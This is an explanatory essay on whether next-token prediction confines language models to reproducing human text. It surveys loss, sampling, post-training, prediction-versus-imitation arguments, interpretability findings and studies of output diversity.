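# Does next-token prediction make language models inherently imitative, and can they improve beyond human text?

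## The argument and the training process it concerns

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers first train these networks to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, then train them further in other ways before releasing them. A common argument, based on the first stage, is that a model that learns by predicting human text can only reproduce what people in aggregate would say and cannot improve itself past that point.

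The argument has several everyday forms, which set different limits on language models. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that language models do not think but "mimic and mirror". Kelsey Piper quotes and disputes this line in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). American Greatness' *Great Writers Aren't Obsolete. AI Makes Them More Valuable Than Ever* puts the limit at the average. It argues that a model learns how a large share of writers would finish a sentence and finishes it that way, so its prose is mediocre by design. A more generous version puts the limit at the smartest person who contributed to the training text. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, describes and rejects this version.

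Another form of the argument concerns self-improvement. In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London argued that a model degenerates when it trains repeatedly on its own output with no outside signal, which researchers call model collapse. A blog post later said Zenil had proved recursive self-improvement mathematically impossible, and an essay at Web Directions criticised the post for its uncompromising framing. Zenil's own conclusion is limited to fully autonomous loops and exempts systems with an external anchor.

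### Predicting a token and scoring the prediction

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or word fragments. Common English words are mostly single tokens. Words in other languages break into more pieces. For example, a 12-word German title in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) becomes 27 tokens.

Given the five tokens "So long and thanks for", a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for all but the smallest of the open models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Jurafsky and Martin's simplified illustration has only four candidates: "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08.

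In training, the right answer is the token that comes next in the collection, so nobody has to label anything. Suppose the next token in the sentence is "all". The training program takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "all". The result is 0.82 if that probability was 0.44, 2.53 if it was 0.08, and 0 if it was 1. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these numbers over all the tokens in the text, and lower is better. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

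A model gets the best score when its probabilities match the proportions in the text. Suppose the same opening occurs many times in the collection, followed by "all" in 60% of cases and "the" in 40%. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.673, the lowest possible. With 0.9 and 0.1 the loss rises to 0.984, and with an even split it is 0.693. This property is the mathematical basis for the claim that the first stage of training rewards a model for matching what people wrote.

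### Sampling and temperature

A model that predicts text can also generate it. Software repeatedly draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, if the drawn token is "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

Developers and users can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. (The formula in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture is equivalent, though it starts from the raw scores behind the probabilities.) Applied to the four candidates above, this gives:

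| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) label temperature 1 as normal sampling and temperature 0 as greedy prediction, which always picks the most likely token. High temperatures flatten the distribution towards pure randomness. Even at temperature 1, a long series of draws will occasionally produce a very unlikely token. The Washington lecturers give an exaggerated example of the result: "The city of Paris is accordion Tuesday gravel." Software therefore often samples only from the most likely tokens.

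So the same trained network can behave quite differently depending on the sampling temperature, which can be changed without further training. At temperature 1, it continues the sentence with "all" 44 times in 100. Near 0, it picks "all" over the other three continuations every time. Anyone who claims that a model reproduces human text has to specify which behavior they mean.

### From base model to deployed system

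A base model has only been trained to predict the next token on a large collection of text. Piper installed OpenAI's GPT-2, a small, old base model, on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the phrase as if it came from the middle of a history book, inventing details about a president who resigned under fire, but gave no name.

Piper concedes that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor, and the wording of her prompt explains part of the result. Jurafsky and Martin note that a base model will often answer a question if the prompt makes an answer the likely continuation, for instance by putting the letter Q before the question and ending with "A:". The model may have the relevant knowledge but produce it only when the user arranges the prompt this way.

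Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. Developers usually start with fine-tuning on examples, also known as instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on instructions and questions paired with suitable responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, so this is imitation too, but of a much smaller and more carefully chosen body of text.

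In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces attempts, something scores them, and the training program changes the parameters to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores derive from people's ratings. As The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) describes it, testers choose which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This step does not measure how well the model matches a text. It also does not necessarily make the model more knowledgeable. GPT-4 scored 90% on an economics exam as a base model and 77% after this training, although the two versions did about equally well across a wide range of tests.

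A newer method replaces the ratings with an automatic check. The reward is verifiable when a program can compute it, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, running software against its tests, or putting a proof through a proof checker. The model attempts each problem, often many times, and training makes the attempts that pass more probable. *Tülu 3*, *DeepSeekMath* and *DeepSeek-R1* established the method, mainly on mathematics and code, according to *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026). That paper extends it to office software, where the program checks whether the model called the right functions in the right order with the right values. A person still has to write the checker and choose the problems, but nobody has to write solutions for the model to copy.

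Finally, a deployed model can output a search query, a command or a program. The surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text that the model continues. This doesn't change the model's parameters, but it brings in information that was in neither the training text nor the parameters, such as today's news or the output of a calculation.

### How developers train and use models in 2026

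Leading companies disclose rather little about their training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists the data sources as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It also mentions subsequent post-training and fine-tuning, and paid workers who help by selecting preferred responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, is about as brief, but states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. According to the card, they produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer, and training teaches them to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

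The K2 Team published far more, including the training data and intermediate versions of each model. It first trained its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and other material. This stage took most of the computing power. The team then continued training with the same next-token objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data, which included records of models acting as agents, using tools to carry out tasks over many steps. For reinforcement learning, the team trained five separate copies, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining where appropriate. Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team merged the five copies into one model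 and fine-tuned it on further demonstrations. Post-training took 13.3 days, including 4.7 days of reinforcement learning.

It is now only roughly true that language models are pre-trained on human text. The K2 Team's pre-training data includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, among them worked solutions, dialogues and rewritten documents. Much of this derives indirectly from human writing, so it does not by itself show that a model can exceed that writing. Pre-training is also less separate from later training than it was. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model, whose pre-training data includes agent records, some of them from the developers' own reinforcement learning runs. In the developers' comparison, a base model with agent data trained more stably under verifiable rewards and ended up performing better than one without. A new base model can therefore be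 trained to predict text that records the behaviour of an earlier model that had learned from rewards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists the model's strengths as computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, most of which involve tools. Someone using a leading model in late 2026 is rarely using a base model, and is often using a model with tools.

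### The five premises

People who make the argument seldom write it out in full. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching human text.
2. That text is an aggregate of many writers, so the model reproduces the aggregate.
3. A model that reproduces the aggregate cannot do better than the people who wrote it.
4. Later training only selects among outputs that the model already produces.
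5. Training a model on its own output adds nothing.

The conclusion is that language models cannot improve past the human record.

Premises 1 to 3 imply a ceiling only for base models. Extending the ceiling to post-trained models also requires premise 4, because reinforcement learning might otherwise teach a model something that its training text did not contain. Premise 5 rules out the remaining way past the ceiling, in which each model writes the training data for a better successor. Someone who derives a ceiling for base models on other grounds, such as the network's design, does not need premises 1 and 2 but still has to defend premises 4 and 5.

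The connection between premises 3 and 4 is weak because "cannot do better" may refer to a model's typical output or to its best. If a developer samples a thousand attempts at a problem and keeps the only one that passes a test, the developer has only selected, as premise 4 allows, but the surviving attempt is much better than a typical one. The conclusion therefore follows only if premise 3 holds in its strong form, which is that no attempt a model has a realistic chance of producing goes beyond what people have achieved. This is much harder to defend than a claim about typical output.

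The premises also don't cover tools. If a model runs an experiment or a program and continues from the result, the new information comes from neither its training text nor its own output. Applying the conclusion to such a system requires the further assumption that this information does not help it improve beyond human text.

Refuting a premise removes support for the conclusion without establishing its opposite, and in each case a more modest argument may survive.

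| Premise, if false | Weaker argument that may remain |
|---|---|
| Training rewards matching human text (1) | The training objective sets no ceiling, but models of finite size with finite data may still stall near human level |
| The model reproduces the aggregate (2) | The ceiling is the best writer instead of the average one |
| Reproducing the aggregate cannot beat its writers (3) | A model may make fewer mistakes than its writers and still discover nothing that was unknown to all of them |
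| Later training only selects (4) | Models gain new abilities only where an automatic check exists |
| Training on a model's own output adds nothing (5) | Such training helps only if something outside the model judges the output |

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim "language models only imitate" can refer to a base model, a post-trained model, or a post-trained model that works with tools and checkers. Evidence about one of these settles little about the others. Piper's GPT-2 transcript is evidence about a poor base model. A theorem found by a model using a proof checker is evidence about the model and checker together, but it doesn't show how much the base model contributed.

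In a comment on Piper's article, one reader raised an objection that conflates the three. The reader wrote that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution, and that almost all the information is in the base model anyway. The first claim is correct as a description of how models produce text, because a deployed model still computes a probability for each possible next token. But a network can emit tokens one at a time whatever process set its probabilities, so this fact alone does not tie a post-trained model to human text. The claim about where the information is located is an informal version of premise 4, which only experiments can decide.

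The people on each side defend or attack several different claims. Harper rejects the idea that language models are intelligent in any recognisably human sense. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom The New Atlantis quotes, has long doubted that they understand anything. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, denies that scaling up language models will lead to human-level AI, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026). Richard Sutton and David Silver, both known for their work on reinforcement learning, want systems to learn from the consequences of their own actions instead of from human examples.

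Among the opponents, Piper mostly defends post-trained models and what they do with tools. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), objects to treating the training objective as a description of what happens inside the network. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute the claim about base models directly in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and deny that training on human text is a fundamental limitation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made statements that support each side. In 2023 he defended next-token prediction as a far deeper task than it seems, and more recently he declared the age of scaling over. These views are consistent because the first is about what the training objective permits and the second is about how far the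 current recipe will go.

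## Predicting human text compared with imitating its writers

Premise 1 correctly describes the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a model for matching human text. But it supports a ceiling on the model's ability only if matching a text takes no more ability than writing it, and that is often false. Predicting a writer means giving the right probability to what they actually wrote, which can be much harder than imitating them by producing something they might have written.

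### Text that is easier to write than to predict

Suppose someone picks the primes 101 and 103, multiplies them and records "10403, 101, 103". Anyone who can multiply can imitate this by picking two other primes. A predictor working from left to right gets 10403 first and has to find its factors. By hand, that means trying 2, 3, 5 and so on up to 101, the 26th prime. If each number counts as one token, a predictor that can only narrow the next number to a three-digit prime has 143 equally likely candidates and a loss of 4.96, while one that can factor has a loss of 0. If the writer had put the product last, multiplication would have been enough to predict it.

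Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, used lists of this kind to argue that a predictor may need more intelligence than the writer. He also gave more ordinary examples, such as the results section of a scientific paper. The scientist has run the experiment and records what happened, while a predictor has to work out the result from the description of the method. AGI Friday adds a medical example, in which doctors see a disease that none of them understands. They can still record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever, but a model would need something like a theory of the disease to predict such records accurately.

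Fiction has the same property. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery that names the criminal near the end. The novelist may have chosen the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards, but a model predicting the name has to infer it from the clues.

A model that predicts text also has to predict the writer's mistakes. Suppose a pupil answers 7 × 8 correctly nine times in ten and otherwise writes 54. The best prediction gives 56 a probability of 0.9 and 54 a probability of 0.1, and to make it, a model has to learn both the right answer and the pupil's habits. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. Sampled at temperature 1, the model would still write 54 one time in ten, so its output would look like the pupil's whatever it had learned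 about multiplication.

In the factoring example, the imitator has an advantage only when free to choose the primes first. Someone who receives the number 10403 and has to continue the line as the writer did must factor it too. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued similarly in a reply to Yudkowsky that continuing a given text so that it looks human is even harder than predicting it. A base model generates from left to right, so when it writes a product before its factors, it has to factor that product unless its internal computation has already determined the primes. Whether the task is called prediction or imitation, the fact that a person wrote a text easily doesn't show that a model can learn to continue it with no more than that person's ability.

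### Yudkowsky's argument and the replies

Yudkowsky wrote the essay against the claim that a model can become only as capable as the smartest contributor to its training text. He argues that some tokens depend on facts no writer could have worked out in advance, such as the outcome of an experiment or the next day's news. Others come from text that people spent hours polishing, while the model has only a fixed number of layers of computation for each token. A model already as capable as any of the writers could still lower its loss by getting better at predicting these tokens, so the training objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level.

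He went further, calling it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human, and inferring that it would be surprising if the models ended up thinking as people do.

Most of the disagreement in the replies was about these additions. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, accepted that the task is not capped at human intelligence but called the comparison with being a human plainly wrong. He argued that human brains also work partly by predicting sensory input, which has no upper limit as a task either. For example, the physicists who detected the Higgs boson had to model the output of enormous numbers of particle collisions. Since both tasks are open-ended, Kulveit argued, the useful comparison is between the two systems' limits in data, design and available computation.

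Christiano also agreed that a model could become much smarter than a person in the limit, but he doubted that one could infer much from the task's difficulty about models far from that limit. He imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but winning a third of the games is unimpressive. He thought that reaching GPT-4's actual loss at predicting text was probably much easier than reaching human performance on the task humans face.

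A commenter called titotal offered chess as a counterexample, arguing that a model trained only on human games would learn to model how a champion thinks and would lose badly to the chess program Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If game records name the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor could play above human level when prompted with a record that names its side as the winner. Titotal answered that this would still be pattern matching on human games, and that GPT models of the time still made illegal moves. Shlomi's proposal requires a predictor far better than any that existed then, as he acknowledged for his more extreme examples.

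These replies do not refute the central claim. One later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* restated it as the claim that once a model reaches human-level ability, further gains in capability would still lower its loss. That is enough to defeat premise 1 as an argument for a ceiling, but it gives no reason to expect that a particular model will surpass human ability. Another reviewer thought the question academic by 2024 because developers no longer trained models purely to predict human text.

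### What the loss rewards and what training finds

An experiment with prime numbers shows how much predicting text can differ from imitating its writer. For *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) generated 100 million lines, each containing two primes below 100,000 and their product. They trained one copy of GPT-2 Medium (about 400 million parameters) to read the primes first, and a second copy to read the same lines backwards, starting with the product. The table compares the models' losses with those of a perfect predictor.

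| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes first, perfect predictor | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 |
| Primes first, trained model | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 |
| Product first, perfect predictor | 0 | 0 | 17.64 |
| Product first, trained model | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 |

The first model partly learned to multiply. The second learned to divide, since it found the smaller prime almost every time when given the product and the larger one. But it barely learned to factor. Its loss of 8.41 on the larger prime means it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 1 in 4,500, compared with about 1 in 7,900 for a model that ignores the product. An ordinary program can factor numbers of this size by trying fewer than 10,000 primes. Factoring would have lowered the loss on every one of those lines, but training did not produce this ability.

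In an easier case, training produced an ability that the source of the data never used. Finzi and colleagues wrote a program that makes a random table of how likely each of eight symbols is to follow each of the others. The program prints part of the table, then a sequence of 512 symbols drawn using the full table. Because it has the full table, it doesn't estimate anything. To reach a low loss, a model has to use the printed part and estimate the missing part from the symbols it has seen so far. The trained model's loss matched that of a predictor that does both. In a harder variant, where the missing information was a few hidden bits scrambled by a simple rule, the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits.

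Finzi and colleagues use this result to argue that a model trained to match a distribution can learn more than what went into generating it. They reason that drawing a sample and estimating the probability of a given sample are different computations, and a model trained on likelihood has to do the second. A predictor with unlimited computing power would need only the generating program, which it could run on every possible hidden input. A predictor with limited computing power needs another strategy, which may be more complex than the program. The demonstrations use small artificial datasets, so they show that this can happen but not how often it happens with human text.

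Human text contains some tokens that are hard to predict and many that are easy, and the loss averages over all of them. Suppose a 1,000-token proof contains one decisive token, and a better model raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by 4.5, but the average over the proof falls by only 0.0045. That is about 0.16% of the average loss of Papadopoulos and colleagues' forward English model, which was 2.88. Predicting commas slightly better could lower the average loss by as much. Training may therefore devote a model's limited capacity to common regularities long before it reaches rare, difficult ones.

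No predictor can get its expected loss below the text's entropy, which is the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. The rest of the loss is a penalty for the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and only this part can shrink. In the earlier example with "all" and "the", the entropy is 0.673. Nobody knows the exact entropy of natural language. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated it by having people guess the next character of a text. According to *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026), recent versions of his game give about 1.22 bits per character for English and 1.20 for Ukrainian, compared with 4.75 for completely random English letters and spaces. Better measurement would probably lower the estimates for both languages.

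Shannon thought that seeing more than about 100 preceding characters would hardly help prediction. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) replaces his human guessers with language models to look for structure over longer stretches of text. As predictors improve, some of what looked like noise turns out to have a pattern, but some patterns will stay out of reach for practical reasons. For example, a 600-digit number fully determines its factors, but they might as well be random to a predictor that cannot compute them. Kulveit made the same distinction about human errors. A model can learn systematic errors, often most simply by emulating the process that produces them, but predicting someone's random slips is closer to predicting lottery numbers.

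### People and models at the same game

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built a website where players guessed the most likely next token at each position in a random passage of web text, seeing the real token after each guess. Sixty people, mostly paid $30 an hour, made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

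Part of the gap arises because people are not used to working with tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably, but they could not tell how much of this came from removing awkward tokens and how much from removing rare names that models predict better than people do.

Training doesn't quite reward guessing the top token, so a second test estimated the players' probabilities. In this test, 54 people saw a passage and two candidate tokens, the real one and one generated by a small version of GPT-2, and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. From 1,640 such comparisons, the researchers concluded that people had a higher loss than the small GPT-2. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy scores because some players found the scoring confusing, they could choose from only 11 probability levels, and people are bad at putting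 exact numbers on their confidence.

Later comparisons point the same way but are more limited. In *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024), 13 people read part of a story and predicted the next clause. For eight clauses that ChatGPT had predicted in a single attempt, none of the six or seven people assigned to each got it right, although ChatGPT may have memorised the stories. Other researchers have compared the predictions themselves. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-2 and similar models mostly gave far too little probability to the words people supply when asked to continue a sentence, often by several orders of magnitude. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that as models became better at predicting words, their probabilities at first agreed more closely with data on human reading, but past a certain point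 agreed less.

So models predict text differently from people, and better models differ more. But all of these tests compare models with people as readers. They do not show that a model's own writing differs from what people write, let alone that it is better.

The 2022 result shows that predicting text and writing it are different skills, because the small models that beat every player could not write as coherently as the players. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including details that don't affect coherence. Predicting web text also rewards knowing many names and facts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also suggests that models may win through stored knowledge, and adds that a system can win and still plan badly. The game hides poor planning because the player sees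 the correct token after every guess and never has to continue from its own mistakes. Someone writing a legal brief or a program has to make many choices that fit together, without that correction.

### How a model decides where to break a line

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking to work out what a person would say, or whether that thinking consists of predicting the person's own reasoning. A model could forecast how a news story ends from its own knowledge of such stories. It could also generate the step-by-step reasoning of a person thinking about the story, and reach the right conclusion because that reasoning is sound. Both methods lower the loss, so researchers have to examine a model's internal computation to find out which one it uses.

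Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic for a narrow task in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model predicting them must predict where the lines break. A person typing can see the margin, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the study, receives only a sequence of numbers standing for tokens, which don't show how long each word is.

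In one of their examples, the line limit is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 50, also called", has 42. The next word, "tin", brings it to 46 and fits. When the atomic number is 13, the next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51, so the correct next token is a line break. The model has to infer the limit from earlier lines, subtract the number of characters in the current line, and compare the remainder with the length of a word it has not yet written. In tests with limits from 15 to 150 characters, the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

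The researchers found that the model adds up the lengths of tokens and represents the running total as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions of its internal state. Components called attention heads, which combine information from different places in the text, rotate this curve against a similar one for the line width, so that the two line up when the end of the line is near. Several heads do this at slightly different distances, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left. The model then combines this estimate with the length of the likely next word.

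To check that the model relies on this, the researchers erased the six dimensions. This made predictions much worse where a line break came next and had little effect elsewhere. The researchers also replaced the pattern for the character count with the pattern for a different count, which changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". They also found character sequences that disrupt the counting.

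The cross-entropy loss penalises a misplaced line break but doesn't specify how to avoid one, and training arrived at the curve in six dimensions as a way to do so. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, compares this to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction without making people think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. The comparison counts against the claim that a next-token predictor must contain only statistics about which words tend to follow others. The line-breaking example doesn't show that the model can do anything people cannot, since any word processor breaks lines correctly. A model might also rely much more on copying people in a task such as proving a theorem, because the training text includes their worked steps.

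## What it means for a model to reproduce aggregate behaviour

According to premise 2, a model reproduces the aggregate behaviour of the people who wrote its training text. "Aggregate" could mean the average of their answers, their most common answer, or a mixture in which each answer appears as often as people give it. Next-token prediction rewards the mixture. A deployed model may produce a narrower mixture, because later training changes how often it gives each answer.

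### Average, most common answer and mixture

Suppose a tree stands in the middle of a track. Of 100 drivers, 60 steer 30 degrees to the left and 40 steer 30 degrees to the right, and all of them miss the tree. The average of their choices is 6 degrees to the left, which hits the tree. The most common choice is 30 degrees to the left. A mixture of their choices goes left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time, so it always misses the tree.

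Bishop (1994), in *Mixture density networks*, pointed out that the average of several correct values is not necessarily correct, and proposed a neural network that outputs a probability distribution instead of one value. In *Imitation Learning*, notes on a Stanford course, Liu applies this to steering. A network that outputs a single angle and learns by minimising squared error learns to output the average angle. Making the network larger doesn't help, because it can still express only one main choice. A network that outputs a probability for each option and learns by minimising cross-entropy can represent left and right as separate options.

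Language models output a probability for each token, and training pushes them to average the writers' probabilities. The tokens "left" and "right" themselves have no average, but averaging or similar pooling can be useful for numerical estimates. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, a forum post, gives the example of a 1906 fair where the median of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was within 9 pounds of the truth.

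At temperature 1, the output of a perfectly trained base model follows the mix of answers in its training text. Near 0, the output is usually a common answer but not always the most common one, because the software picks one token at a time. Suppose 45% of writers name Paris as their favourite city, 30% New York and 25% New Orleans. The most likely first word is "New", at 55%, and the most likely second word is then "York", so the model answers New York although more people chose Paris. Low temperatures can also filter out individual writers' errors, which is one way for a model to outperform them.

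The mediocre prose that the American Greatness essay predicts from language models would therefore come from sampling at a low temperature. At temperature 1, a base model should produce unusual sentences, including brilliant and terrible ones, about as often as people write them.

### How context changes the mixture

The shares in the mixture depend on the text so far. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, express this with a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

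P(y | x) = Σᵢ w(i | x) · Pᵢ(y | x)

If x is the text so far and y is a possible continuation, the model's probability for y is the sum of w(i | x) Pᵢ(y | x) over all writers i. Here Pᵢ(y | x) is the probability that writer i would continue x with y, and w(i | x) is the probability, given x, that writer i wrote it. By Bayes' rule, w(i | x) is proportional to writer i's share of the collection multiplied by the probability that this writer would have produced x.

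Suppose 70% of the people who write about a symptom are laypeople, who all give answer A, and 30% are doctors, who all give answer B. With no other information about the writer, the model gives B a probability of 30%. If the prompt includes a sentence that a doctor is nine times more likely to write than a layperson, the doctors' weight becomes 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, against 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for the laypeople, and the probability of B rises to 2.7 / 3.4, or about 79%. A second, independent sentence of the same kind would raise it to 97%. Near temperature 0, the first sentence alone switches the answer from A to B.

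The same process helps keep a single answer consistent. If the model samples an opening that only a doctor would write, that opening becomes part of x, and the laypeople's weight falls for the rest of the answer. The model therefore doesn't have to follow a doctor's first sentence with a layperson's second.

A prompt can select a subgroup of writers, which may be small and skilled. But in an exact mixture of writers the weights add up to 1, so the probability of an answer can't exceed the highest probability that any single writer gives it, and an answer that no writer would give has a probability of zero. If each doctor is right 80% of the time, adding medical vocabulary to the prompt can't raise the model's accuracy above 80% at temperature 1.

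A prompt also can't separate writers whose text looks the same or select directly for truth. Asking for the correct answer favours whatever people tend to write after such a request. In a related result, Abreu and colleagues show that a mixture of two experts can do better than both only if the expert who is better on a question also tends to be the likelier source of text about it. If people with a misconception about a disease write most of the text about it, the mixture favours the misconception.

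These limits apply to an exact mixture of writers. A real model has to generalise to prompts that are not in its training text, and it may combine what different writers knew in ways that none of them did.

### Whether models infer who is writing

The formula describes an ideal predictor, but a real model isn't told who wrote a text. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) surveyed earlier experiments and argued that models infer properties of the likely writer from the text, including intentions, beliefs and goals, and that these inferences influence what they generate next.

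Chess allows a more exact test, because players have Elo ratings of their skill. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a 50-million-parameter model to predict the next character in the move records of 16 million online games, without the players' ratings. He then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal state, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network, so about 21 percentage points of the accuracy came from what the model had learned.

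Karvonen also tested whether the model uses this estimate. He derived a "skill vector" from the difference between the model's internal states in games by strong and weak players, and added it to the model's state during play. Against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, this raised the model's win rate slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 11.9%. When each game began with 20 random moves, the model won 16.7% of games without the skill vector and 43.2% with it. Karvonen suggests that random moves may look like the play of weak players, so the model continues as a weak player would. If so, the random moves led the model to imitate the wrong subgroup of players, and it could play better than it ordinarily did.

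*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) examined this gap in Maia-2, a model that takes a rating as input and predicts the moves of human players at that rating. The study therefore doesn't test whether the model can infer a rating. The researchers selected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, in the model's internal state. The probes' average accuracy was about 96% and hardly varied with the rating.

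The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which converts the internal state into a move. This raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8% in new positions. The training targets were moves the model already found at its highest rating, so the experiment only recovered existing ability. It shows that a model can retain a strong player's knowledge while imitating a weak one, as Yudkowsky's actress does. These experiments concern skill in a game with exact ratings. They don't test whether a model can recognise a particular author, and a moral or political viewpoint is much harder to measure than a chess rating.

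To reproduce a mixture, a model also has to give each answer the right share. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 recorded conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. A language model played the person being persuaded, with a persona that matched the real participant, and the researchers compared its donations with the real ones. The spread of donations was closer to the human one when the model proposed several replies with probabilities at each turn and the software drew one of them than when the model wrote a single reply in the usual way. When it proposed several replies, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on real conversations, but GPT-4.1's language remained more complex than people's.

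Models can also produce too much variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares how similar models' outputs are to one another with how similar the texts they are supposed to match are to one another. It finds that outputs can be too varied or too similar, depending on the model and the dataset.

### How similar the answers of deployed models are

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries, such as writing a motto for a social media page. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1. Software converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were. Unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones score 1.

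When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto, and most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that two answers to the same request will be similar even if they express different ideas, because they share a topic, format and length. Among the original models' answers, pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study had found 61% of all pairs above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some sameness therefore remains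 after this correction, but the similarity scores exaggerate it.

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and the rest used a variety of rarer images, including a glacier and a calligrapher. Nobody has established that this concentration is greater than among people, who have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that produces "river" 80% of the time might be accurately reproducing the mixture of human answers. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

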